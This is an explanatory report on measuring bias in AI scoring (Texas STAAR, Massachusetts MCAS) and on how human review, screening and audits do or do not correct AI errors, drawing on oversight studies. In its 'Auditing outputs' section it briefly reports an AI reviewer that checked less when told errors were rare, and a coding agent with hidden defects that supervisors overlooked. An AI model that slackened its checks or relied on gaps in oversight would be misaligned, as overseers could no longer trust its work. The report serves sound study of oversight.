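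If every grade drops, the number below a cut-off fixed in advance does change, because the cut-off doesn't depend on the current batch. If grades follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a drop of one point raises the number below 2 from about 13 to about 228 in every 10,000. But weaker essays would produce the same rise, so the count alone can't show whether the grading is biased.

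### Human scores as a reference

People can supply a better reference by scoring some of the same outputs. Say a model and a person each score 400 essays, chosen at random, without seeing each other's scores. The model averages 0.3 points lower, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.05,$$

so the gap is six standard errors wide, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4 points. No single essay would have revealed it, because a disagreement of one point is ordinary when the differences vary this much.

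The 400 essays must be a random sample. Even an unbiased model's 400 lowest scores would be lower on average than the scores people gave the same essays, because extreme scores tend to contain large errors. Reviewers' verdicts on flagged outputs are therefore a poor measure of bias.

Once the operator knows the bias, a program can add 0.3 to every score, including those of essays nobody has read. This corrects the average but not the individual disagreements, and it assumes the bias is the same for everyone.

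### Comparing groups and dates

A model might be fair on average but harsh towards one group. For example, it might give essays from school A an average of 5.2 and essays from school B an average of 4.6. The pupils at school B may write less well, or the model may undervalue their writing, and its scores alone don't show which. If people also give averages of 5.2 and 4.6, the model has reproduced a difference that people see. If people give 5.2 and 4.9, the model is 0.3 points too harsh on school B.

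This comparison needs more essays than the overall one. With 200 essays from each school and the same spread of differences as before, the standard error is 0.10, so a gap of 0.3 is only three standard errors. Reaching six standard errors would take 800 from each. Comparing the model with human scorers also can't reveal a prejudice it learned from them.

Manufacturers have long used control charts to detect changes over time. The operator plots the average of each day's outputs around a centre line taken from past data, with limits three standard errors above and below it. Suppose a model scores 100 essays a day, and its past scores have averaged 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is 0.2, so the limits are 4.4 and 5.6. If the model becomes 0.3 points harsher, a day's average has only about a 7% chance of falling below 4.4, so detecting the change takes 15 days on average.

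Plotting the difference between the model's and people's scores reveals the change much sooner. If people score the same 100 essays and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the limits are 0.3 either side of zero, and the same change pushes the average difference below the lower limit about every second day. A weaker group of pupils would not trigger this chart, because people would give them lower scores too. A chart of the model's scores alone also never shows a bias that existed from the first day, since the centre line already includes it.

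### Rater fit statistics

Testing specialists had to find unreliable human raters long before computers scored essays. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts a score from the pupil's ability $\theta$, the difficulty of the task $\delta$ and the severity of the rater $\alpha$:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of a score of $k$, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from $k-1$ to $k$. The model yields an expected score $E$ and a variance $W$ for each essay, and two fit statistics compare them with the scores $x$ that a rater actually gave to $N$ essays:

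$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(x-E)^2}{W} \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-E)^2}{\sum W}$$

Infit and outfit are both close to 1 if the rater varies about as much as the model predicts. A few very surprising scores affect outfit strongly and infit less. A common rule of thumb accepts values between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher values suggest an erratic rater, and lower values suggest one who varies too little, for instance by giving almost everybody a middling score.

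Fit statistics detect erratic raters but can miss consistently severe ones, whose severity shows up in $\alpha$ instead. If each essay has a variance of 0.64, a rater who misses the expected score by 1.2 points, as often upwards as downwards, has an infit of 1.44/0.64, or 2.25. A rater who is consistently one point too harsh can have an infit near 1, because the model gives that rater a higher $\alpha$ and lowers the expected scores to match.

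An operator can include a language model as another rater if people have scored some of the same essays. Without that overlap, the calculation can't separate a harsh rater from weak essays. Like the z-score, it also can't detect harshness that all the raters share equally, because adding $c$ to every $\alpha$ and subtracting it from every $\delta$ leaves all the predictions unchanged.

### Essay scoring in Texas

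Texas has used an automated scoring engine on millions of answers and has human scores to compare with the engine's. Not everyone would call the engine's scoring errors hallucinations. A wrong grade presents something false as fact, but it contains no invented statement, and state officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT.

The exam is called STAAR, and the engine has scored its written answers since December 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every answer written in English first, and people then score at least a quarter of them. People score all the answers to the Spanish tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading tests by the engine's supplier, Cambium, describes three routes to a human scorer:

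- a random sample of about 10%;
- answers with unusual features, such as many words that the engine did not meet in training, or a very short essay with a score above the minimum;
- answers in the lowest 10% by the engine's confidence that a person would give the same score.

In spring 2024, these routes sent about 28% of 9.7 million answers to people, who scored them without seeing the engine's score. Their score then replaced the engine's. The second and third routes are outlier screens, and the random sample is the outside reference. For that sample, the table shows how far the engine's average essay scores were above or below people's. Essays can receive up to 4 points for conventions (grammar and spelling) and up to 6 for ideas.

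| Engine's average minus people's | Random sample | Low-confidence essays |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3, conventions | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Grade 3, ideas | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| English I, conventions | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| English I, ideas | +0.09 | +0.11 |

In English I, a high school course, the engine was much harsher on conventions when its confidence was low, so the confidence screen sent many of the worst-affected essays to human scorers. In grade 3, the gap was almost the same in flagged and unflagged essays. Human scorers corrected the flagged essays, but the gap remained in the rest, where only the random sample could reveal it.

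The gaps are real but small. The English I sample contained 42,086 essays, so even if the differences had a standard deviation of 1.0, a gap of 0.12 would be about 25 standard errors. Cambium accepts gaps of up to 0.15 standard deviations of the scores, and the English I gap was 0.08 standard deviations. Every essay question also met this limit for every group of pupils. But checking each group separately doesn't test the difference between groups. In grade 3 conventions, the engine was harsh by 0.15 standard deviations on White pupils and by 0.08 on Latino pupils.

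### The rise in zeros

Critics of the engine pointed to a rise in essays scored zero. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025* reports that zeros in English I rose from 25% in spring 2023, when people scored everything, to 40% in spring 2024, and in English II from 25% to 31%. The agency attributes the increases to single essay questions varying in difficulty from year to year.

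Texas AFT, a teachers' union, cites a larger jump, from about a quarter of English II responses scoring zero in spring 2023 to about eight in ten that fall. Many pupils in the fall round were retaking the test after failing it, so comparing the two rounds also means comparing different groups of pupils.

The random sample avoids both problems, because people and the engine scored the same essays. People gave zero for ideas to 32% of the English I essays in it, and the engine to 28%. The engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in all eight grades. (An essay with no points for ideas gets none for conventions either.)

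However, this reference has a gap, because no person checks the essays that the program automatically scores as zero before drawing the sample. These essays are blank, have fewer than nine words, are mainly in Spanish, consist mostly of repeated text, refuse the task, or copy at least 80% of their text from the exam. They make up about 10% of all essays and 12% of those in English I.

By a rough calculation, if people had scored every English I essay that didn't get an automatic zero, and had given zeros at the same rate as in the sample, those zeros would make up 28% of all essays. Adding the automatic zeros gives about 40%, which matches the published rate. Even if people would have given points to every essay with an automatic zero, the 28% would still be above the previous year's 25%, so the engine can't account for the whole rise in English I. In English II the same lower limit is 21%,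 so the automatic rules could in principle explain that rise. This is unlikely, because human scorers have similar rules for blank, copied and insufficient answers, but only checking a sample of the automatic zeros could rule it out.

Human standards could also have become stricter. Cambium retrains the engine during each exam season on that season's human scores, so the engine's scores would become stricter too and would still agree with the human scores.

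### What requested rescoring can show

School districts can ask for a person to rescore a test, which costs $50 if the score stays the same. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests on reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about 21% of the requests. People had originally given 42% of the scores that rose, although they score only about a quarter of the answers, so not all the corrections were to the engine's scores. This doesn't mean that people are worse scorers than the engine, since they get the difficult answers.

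Rescoring makes scores rise even without any bias, for two reasons. Districts choose tests that they expect to gain, and in 2025 the agency did not let a review lower a score, as the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains. If an unbiased engine and an unbiased person disagree on half of all essays, equally often in each direction, a quarter of rescored essays go up and none go down. Some disagreement is normal. In the 2024 random sample, people and the engine gave identical scores to 61% of English I essays for conventions and 59% for ideas.

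The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain in this way. Dallas submitted about 450 tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of ten. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. In the 2024 sample, human and engine scores for third-grade essays differed by two or more points in only 7.5% of cases on conventions and 7.2% on ideas. Something may well have gone wrong in 2025, but teachers who had read the essays could also have picked out the few that were badly scored. The random sample for that year would show how common such large differences were.

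In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which is right. David DeMatthews, an education researcher quoted by the Austin Chronicle, finds the results concerning but not decisive. The agency told the newspaper that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine's scores don't match human scores.

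In December 2025 Texas began automatically rescoring the essays of pupils within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This helps pupils who just missed a level because of an error, but it can only increase the number who reach one, because nobody rechecks pupils who barely reached theirs. A rise in pass rates after rescoring is therefore not evidence that the engine scores too harshly. State law will require such rescoring from the 2027–28 school year (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*), when three shorter tests will replace STAAR (Texas Public Radio, *STAAR scores are out*, 2026).

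Reviewers found a different shared error in 2026 on questions that the engine does not score. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 pupils gained credit after experts reviewed answers of a word or a short phrase. The agency gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of an answer that might deserve credit. A scoring key that rejects this spelling does so for every pupil, so no individual score looks odd, and somebody has to read the rejected answers to notice the error.

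### The Massachusetts error

A teacher's reading also exposed an error in Massachusetts in 2025. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of press coverage, reports that a technical problem gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays. The state sends preliminary results to districts so that they can report mistakes, and in mid-July a teacher in Lowell reported scores that did not fit the essays. The contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others, and the problem was solved in early August. One reader thought that the scores of two essays were off by one and two points, and gave six out of seven to a third that had originally scored zero.

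Averages would hardly have revealed this. Even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the state average would have fallen by only 0.011 points. The rater's fit statistics would also have looked normal. If the expected score of each affected essay was five standard deviations above the zero it received, each would have added 25 to the outfit sum instead of about 1. But fewer than one essay in 500 was affected, so the outfit would have risen only from 1.00 to about 1.04.

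A check on individual essays could have worked much better. A zero from a pupil who did well on the rest of the exam is a clear outlier, and a person could read the essay in a few minutes. Some of these zeros would be genuine, for instance if the pupil ran out of time. A random sample of 10% would also have contained about 140 of the wrong scores. The largest disagreements between people and the engine would have stood out, even though the average barely moved.

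### Telling a bias from a true result

To find out whether a cluster of extreme scores reflects bias, the operator can draw one random sample from the cluster and another from comparable outputs outside it. People then score the two samples mixed together, without seeing the original scores, and are free to score higher or lower than the model did. The sampling has to include outputs that normally bypass human scorers, such as the automatic zeros in Texas. If people confirm the low scores, the outputs are probably weak. If people's scores exceed the model's by more inside the cluster than outside it, the model is biased against that kind of output. If they exceed the model's by the same amount in both samples, that points to a general bias.

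The human scorers' standards also need checking. In Texas, current scorers could grade 400 English I essays from spring 2023, mixed in with recent ones. About 25% of all English I essays got a zero that year. If current scorers gave zeros to 35% of the sample, standards would have tightened, because chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than about four percentage points. If they gave zeros to about 25%, the later rise would have to come from weaker writing or a harder question. Comparable groups of pupils could then answer both years' questions, and a higher share of zeros on the later question would mean it was harder.

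## Whether human review corrects what is flagged

Flagging an error does not correct it. Somebody has to recognise that the output is wrong and replace it, so the share of all errors that a screen and its reviewers correct together is

$$\text{errors corrected} = r \times c$$

where $r$ is the recall of the screen and $c$ the share of flagged errors that the reviewers correct. If the screen flags 70% of the errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, 56% of all errors disappear. In the batch of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, the reviewers correct 280, overlook 70 and never see the other 150. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%.

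Reviewers can also introduce errors. The same screen sends them 950 correct outputs, and if they wrongly change 5% of these, they create about 48 new errors. Review then removes a net 232 errors, or 46%. If reviewers wrongly changed 29% of the correct outputs, the new errors would cancel out their corrections.

### From a flag to a verdict

Suppose a firm has a model extract the notice period from thousands of supplier contracts, and the screen flags one answer, "60 days". The firm holds the answer for review so that nobody cancels a contract based on it in the meantime. If the answer is urgent, the firm can release it with a warning that it is unchecked. That might be acceptable for a search result but hardly for a payment.

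The reviewer then opens the contract and writes down the notice period before seeing the model's answer, because someone who has already read "60 days" may look for a clause that confirms it. Human scorers in Texas likewise grade essays without seeing the engine's score. The reviewer doesn't see the outlier score either, though the operator can use it to decide which outputs to review first. For a long summary, the reviewer has to read the model's text first to know what to check, so the operator can instead show each claim next to the passage that should support it.

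If the reviewer also finds 60 days, the firm releases the answer. If the reviewer finds 90, a second reader checks the contract without seeing either answer. In the batch of 10,000, the second reader would check about 328 disagreements (280 real corrections and 48 mistaken ones) instead of all 1,300 flagged outputs. This second check protects against mistaken changes, but not against the 70 errors the reviewer accepted. Catching those would require a second reading of outputs on which the reviewer and the model agree.

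A verdict should record why the screen flagged an output as well as whether the output was wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 flags on answers about heart disease, in which 284 (47%) were real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were mistakes by the automatic verifier. The rest involved deviations between sources (50) or mismatched versions (37). A high share of verifier mistakes is a reason to adjust the verifier or its threshold, while a version mismatch is a reason to improve document management. Most confirmed hallucinations were subtle. Two thirds concerned a numerical limit or the strength and logic of a recommendation, and only a tenth were invented attributions, so a reviewer who checked only whether the cited guideline existed would have missed most of them.

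The firm can then use the verdicts to adjust the threshold. Suppose reviewers correct 4 errors among the 200 flagged outputs closest to the threshold. At €5 per review and €200 per missed error, the firm has spent €1,000 to save €800, so it should flag fewer outputs. It can't tell from these verdicts whether it should flag more, because they don't cover unflagged outputs.

A second model can do some of the reviewing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models audited work that was either correct or flawed. They missed 1.4% of the flawed work and raised false alarms on 39% of the correct work. When they also saw a detailed record of how the work had been done, they missed none of the flawed work, but false alarms rose to 60%. The record would be worth using only if missing an error were about fifteen times as bad as raising a false alarm. At the rates measured without the record, a model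 placed between the screen and the reviewers would cut the 1,300 flagged outputs to about 716 and miss only 5 of the 350 errors. These estimates are optimistic if a firm's errors are harder to recognise than those in the test.

### Highlights in search answers and code

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how people respond to flags. In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The last comparison included a car whose cargo space the tool often understated, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. On this task, 93% of the people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked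 about it again, although it was unusually small for such a large car.

The second experiment tested highlighting with 120 people, using three versions of a tool built on GPT-3. The first showed plain text, the second marked numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and the third also marked the other numbers in green. On the task where the model tended to err, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours.

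The improvement came mostly from people who asked a follow-up question. Among those who had requested the whole comparison in one query, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the preceding task, where the answer was correct, 5 of 24 people with highlights did so. The red highlights therefore led people to follow up more often when the answer was wrong, but about half still accepted the first answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report that schemes with more than two colours worked less well in pilot tests.

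This experiment measures how people respond when a flag is correct. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last task, so that its errors on that query would usually come with low confidence. Naturally occurring errors would often have appeared in plain text or even in green.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested what happens when highlights mark the wrong places. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens the model had given low probabilities, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The team had identified these likely edits by asking six programmers to fix each piece of code and marking whatever at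 least four of them changed.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting the tokens likely to be edited made programmers significantly faster than highlighting improbable ones. Highlighting improbable tokens did not significantly change their speed compared with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The improbable tokens were often harmless, such as the name of a new variable or the start of a function, and one participant called these highlights "noise" and ignored them.

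Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total, so the amount of highlighting does not explain the difference. But other programmers had already corrected the same errors, which gave the edit-based highlights an advantage that no firm would have with new code. The result shows how useful accurate highlights could be, and gives little reason to expect token probabilities alone to produce them.

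### Results with and without review

Measuring what review achieves requires counting the errors left afterwards. The closest published comparison is *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They built an AI fact-checker and had it judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, 50 times each. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the most common one. Crowd workers, usually several per sentence, judged the same sentences, and careful human labels served as the correct answers.

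The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and the crowd workers' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, and the workers' majority verdict on 71.3%. Replacing the fact-checker's verdicts on those 280 sentences with the workers' raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the workers could see the web evidence the fact-checker had collected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

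| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Wrong verdicts among all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI fact-checker | 236 |
| People without help | 205 |
| People who saw the collected evidence | 167 |
| Perfect reviewers (hypothetical) | 125 |

The screen flagged about 47% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of about 10%. Even perfect reviewers could have removed only the errors it flagged. The actual reviewers removed a net 13% of all errors without help and 29% with the evidence. Results on new sentences would probably be somewhat worse, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on these sentences. The method also used several readers per sentence, which many firms could not afford.

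*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study also co-authored by Rishub Jain, found almost no benefit. In it, GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people answered questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence to decide when to replace the model's answer with people's raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers. The study was far too small to establish whether this gain was real.

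The two studies differ mainly in whether the reviewers knew more than the model. Jain and colleagues' workers could look up facts on the web, and they were more accurate than the fact-checker wherever it was unsure. In the later study, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was of little use in identifying those questions. On the deception questions, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level. The participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better on the science questions. Before building a review process, a firm can test whether its own reviewers know more than the model by having them answer a sample of low-confidence items without help.

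### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured it in ten experiments, averaging 72 people each, that varied what workers saw of the fact-checker's work. Without help, individual workers were right on 61.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong. With search results and evidence, they were right on 64.0%, which is not a significant change. But when they saw the verdict with either its confidence or the reasoning, they did significantly worse than with no help. This happened even though the displayed confidence on these sentences was never above 62% and the instructions warned that the verdict could be incorrect.

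Showing reviewers the evidence alone raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised this to about 85%, but reviewers became less accurate on sentences it had misjudged, which offset the gain. These results favour showing reviewers the source and hiding the model's verdict and score. In a later round, however, the same pool of workers had become more skilled and no longer gained from the evidence, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

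Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers to low-confidence questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that people who saw an AI helper's confidence were more likely to follow its wrong advice when it was overconfident, and less likely when its confidence was appropriate.

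Reviewers also miss errors without any influence from the model. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of passport-style photographs to 801 untrained people without telling them the algorithm's decision. Some pairs were false matches, meaning photographs of two different people that a commercial face recognition program would have matched as the same person. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at looser security settings and 21% of those that occur even at much stricter settings. The pairs that the program mismatched at strict settings also looked more alike to people.

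Strict settings still leave fewer errors overall, because the programs made about a hundred times fewer false matches at those settings, while reviewers' misses rose only two and a half times. The reviewers also failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches. Nine of the twelve pairs each reviewer saw showed different people, which may have made reviewers too ready to answer "different". Reviewers of text might have similar trouble with a model's confident errors, since these can also seem plausible to a reader, but the experiment did not test text.

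Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on its size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point alterations, 41% of three-point alterations and 55% of four-point alterations. They caught 44% overall and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers of the 1,300 flagged outputs would object to 154 errors and 95 correct outputs. If they changed everything they objected to, the net reduction could be as low as 59 of the 500 errors. This is a strong argument for having a second reader check disagreements.

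### When most flags are false

At a precision of 27%, nearly three of every four flagged outputs are correct, so reviewers may start to approve them without reading closely. Hospitals have long had this problem with alarms. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) summarises research in which often more than 70% of alerts from patient monitors required no action, and staff overrode more than 90% of alerts from some decision-support systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where real attacks are rare.

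High override rates alone do not demonstrate fatigue. If 90% of alerts are false, a perfectly attentive doctor will override 90% of them. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) uses override rates of 49% to 96% for drug alerts to estimate how many were false. To demonstrate fatigue, a study would have to show that people override a larger share of true alerts when false ones become more common.

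If reviewers correct a smaller share of errors when they have more outputs to check, flagging more outputs can leave more errors uncorrected. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this for AI agents that ask a person to approve their actions. As an invented example, suppose a strict threshold flags 500 outputs containing half of all errors, and attentive reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, or 40% of the total. A looser threshold flags 1,300 outputs containing 70% of all errors, but the tired reviewers correct only half of those, or 35% of the total. The looser threshold would lead to more corrections only if reviewers still corrected more than 57% of the errors they saw.

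An operator can find out where this happens by planting errors. If reviewers correct 40 of 50 planted errors, their correction rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. Repeating the test at different workloads shows whether the rate falls. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because reviewers will catch obvious errors even when tired.

Sorting alerts by outlier strength can also help, because reviewers who start with the strongest find more errors while they are fresh. In the hospital study, the share of alerts that were justified rose from 25% among the weakest outliers to 66% among the strongest. However, the study used past records and did not measure how staff responded.

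### Auditing outputs that the screen did not flag

A screen might also make people less careful with the outputs it doesn't flag. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites earlier research on automation in which people paid less attention to whatever a machine was handling. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or had hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. This shows that people overlook errors when nothing warns them, but the abstract reports no comparison with and without flags, so it doesn't show that a screen makes people less careful.

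Vasconcelos and colleagues' data give no sign that highlighting likely edits made programmers neglect the rest of the code. With highlights, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that the tool would have highlighted, of which they kept only 53.5%. By a rough calculation, they kept about 87% of the remaining tokens, the same as with highlights.

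*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a clearer effect, though in an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts of financial figures, 30% of which were wrong. It looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when its instructions gave the error rate as 3% than when they gave the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but a person who assumes that unflagged outputs are almost always correct would have the same reason to check less.

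An audit, in which people check a random sample of unflagged outputs, replaces this assumption with a measurement. If 150 errors remain among the 8,700 unflagged outputs in the batch, a sample of 300 should contain about five. If it contains none, the operator can calculate the highest error rate $q$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

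This means at most about 87 errors among the 8,700. If there were 150 errors, a sample of 300 would contain none only about once in 190 attempts. A finding of five errors in the sample is compatible with anything from about 47 to 335 errors in the whole group.

These limits assume the auditors recognise every error. If they find only 80%, the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Auditors are likely to be more careful if they don't know which outputs the screen has passed, so the operator should mix the sample with flagged outputs and remove the labels. Planted errors can test the screen as well as the reviewers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) put 90 mistakes into 15 research papers to estimate the recall of an AI checker. Planting errors requires far fewer readings than random sampling, but it measures recall only on the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

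Checking unflagged outputs more widely also changes which improvement is worth most. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefit cases. In its combined scheme, cases without an AI flag remained eligible for ordinary review, whereas flagged cases got no further check. The scheme suffered more when reviewers failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI failed to flag them. If ordinary review corrects a share $a$ of the errors that the screen misses, the formula becomes

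$$\text{errors corrected} = rc + (1-r)a.$$

With a recall of 70%, a correction rate of 80% and an $a$ of 40%, people correct 68% of all errors. Raising recall by ten percentage points increases this to 72%, and raising the correction rate by ten points instead increases it to 75%. A firm that already has a second check may therefore gain more from training its reviewers than from buying a better screen.

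### The dispute over human oversight

A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website for professional advice, gives the main arguments for and against human review. In favour, review can stop a false claim before it does damage. A later audit may reveal a pattern of errors, but it can't undo the harm to someone whose lawyer has already filed an invented case. General rules on the use of AI reduce the risk but don't verify any particular output.

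However, firms adopt AI because it is fast, and they lose that speed if people read everything it produces. Reviewers are also biased towards what they expect to find. A lawyer who asks for cases that support an argument and gets a plausible list is unlikely to doubt it. The commentary therefore describes review as a sensible idea that is often inadequate in practice.

A screen only partly resolves the objection about volume, since it reduces the reading from 10,000 outputs to 1,300 but leaves 150 errors unread. The objection about bias applies mainly to reviewers who see the model's answer first, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a different display can reduce that bias. Controls other than human review can also act before harm occurs. A program can look up every cited case in a legal database and block those that do not exist, and the commentary itself recommends checking drafts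 against such databases. A lookup would not detect a real case that the model has misdescribed, so somebody would still have to read it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that grade exams or select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their outputs, stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must correct. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that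 already fall under EU safety law.

### A trial of screening and review

A firm could settle the question for its own outputs by randomly dividing them into three groups. Nobody reviews the first group. In the second, reviewers read a random 13% of the outputs, and in the third, they read the 13% with the highest outlier scores. Experts who don't know which group an output came from then check a random sample of the final versions from each group, including outputs that nobody reviewed, and count the remaining errors.

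The group with random review is needed to separate the effect of the screen from the effect of the reviewers' work. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, random review should leave 4.5% of outputs wrong, and a screen that flags 70% of errors should leave 2.2%. The experts would have to check about 1,000 outputs from each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reviewers correct only 40% of the errors they see, the rates would be 4.7% and 3.6%, and the experts would have to check about 4,800 outputs from each group.

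The trial should run for months, because the effects of fatigue and practice take time to appear. It should also record how serious each remaining error is and how many correct outputs the reviewers made wrong.
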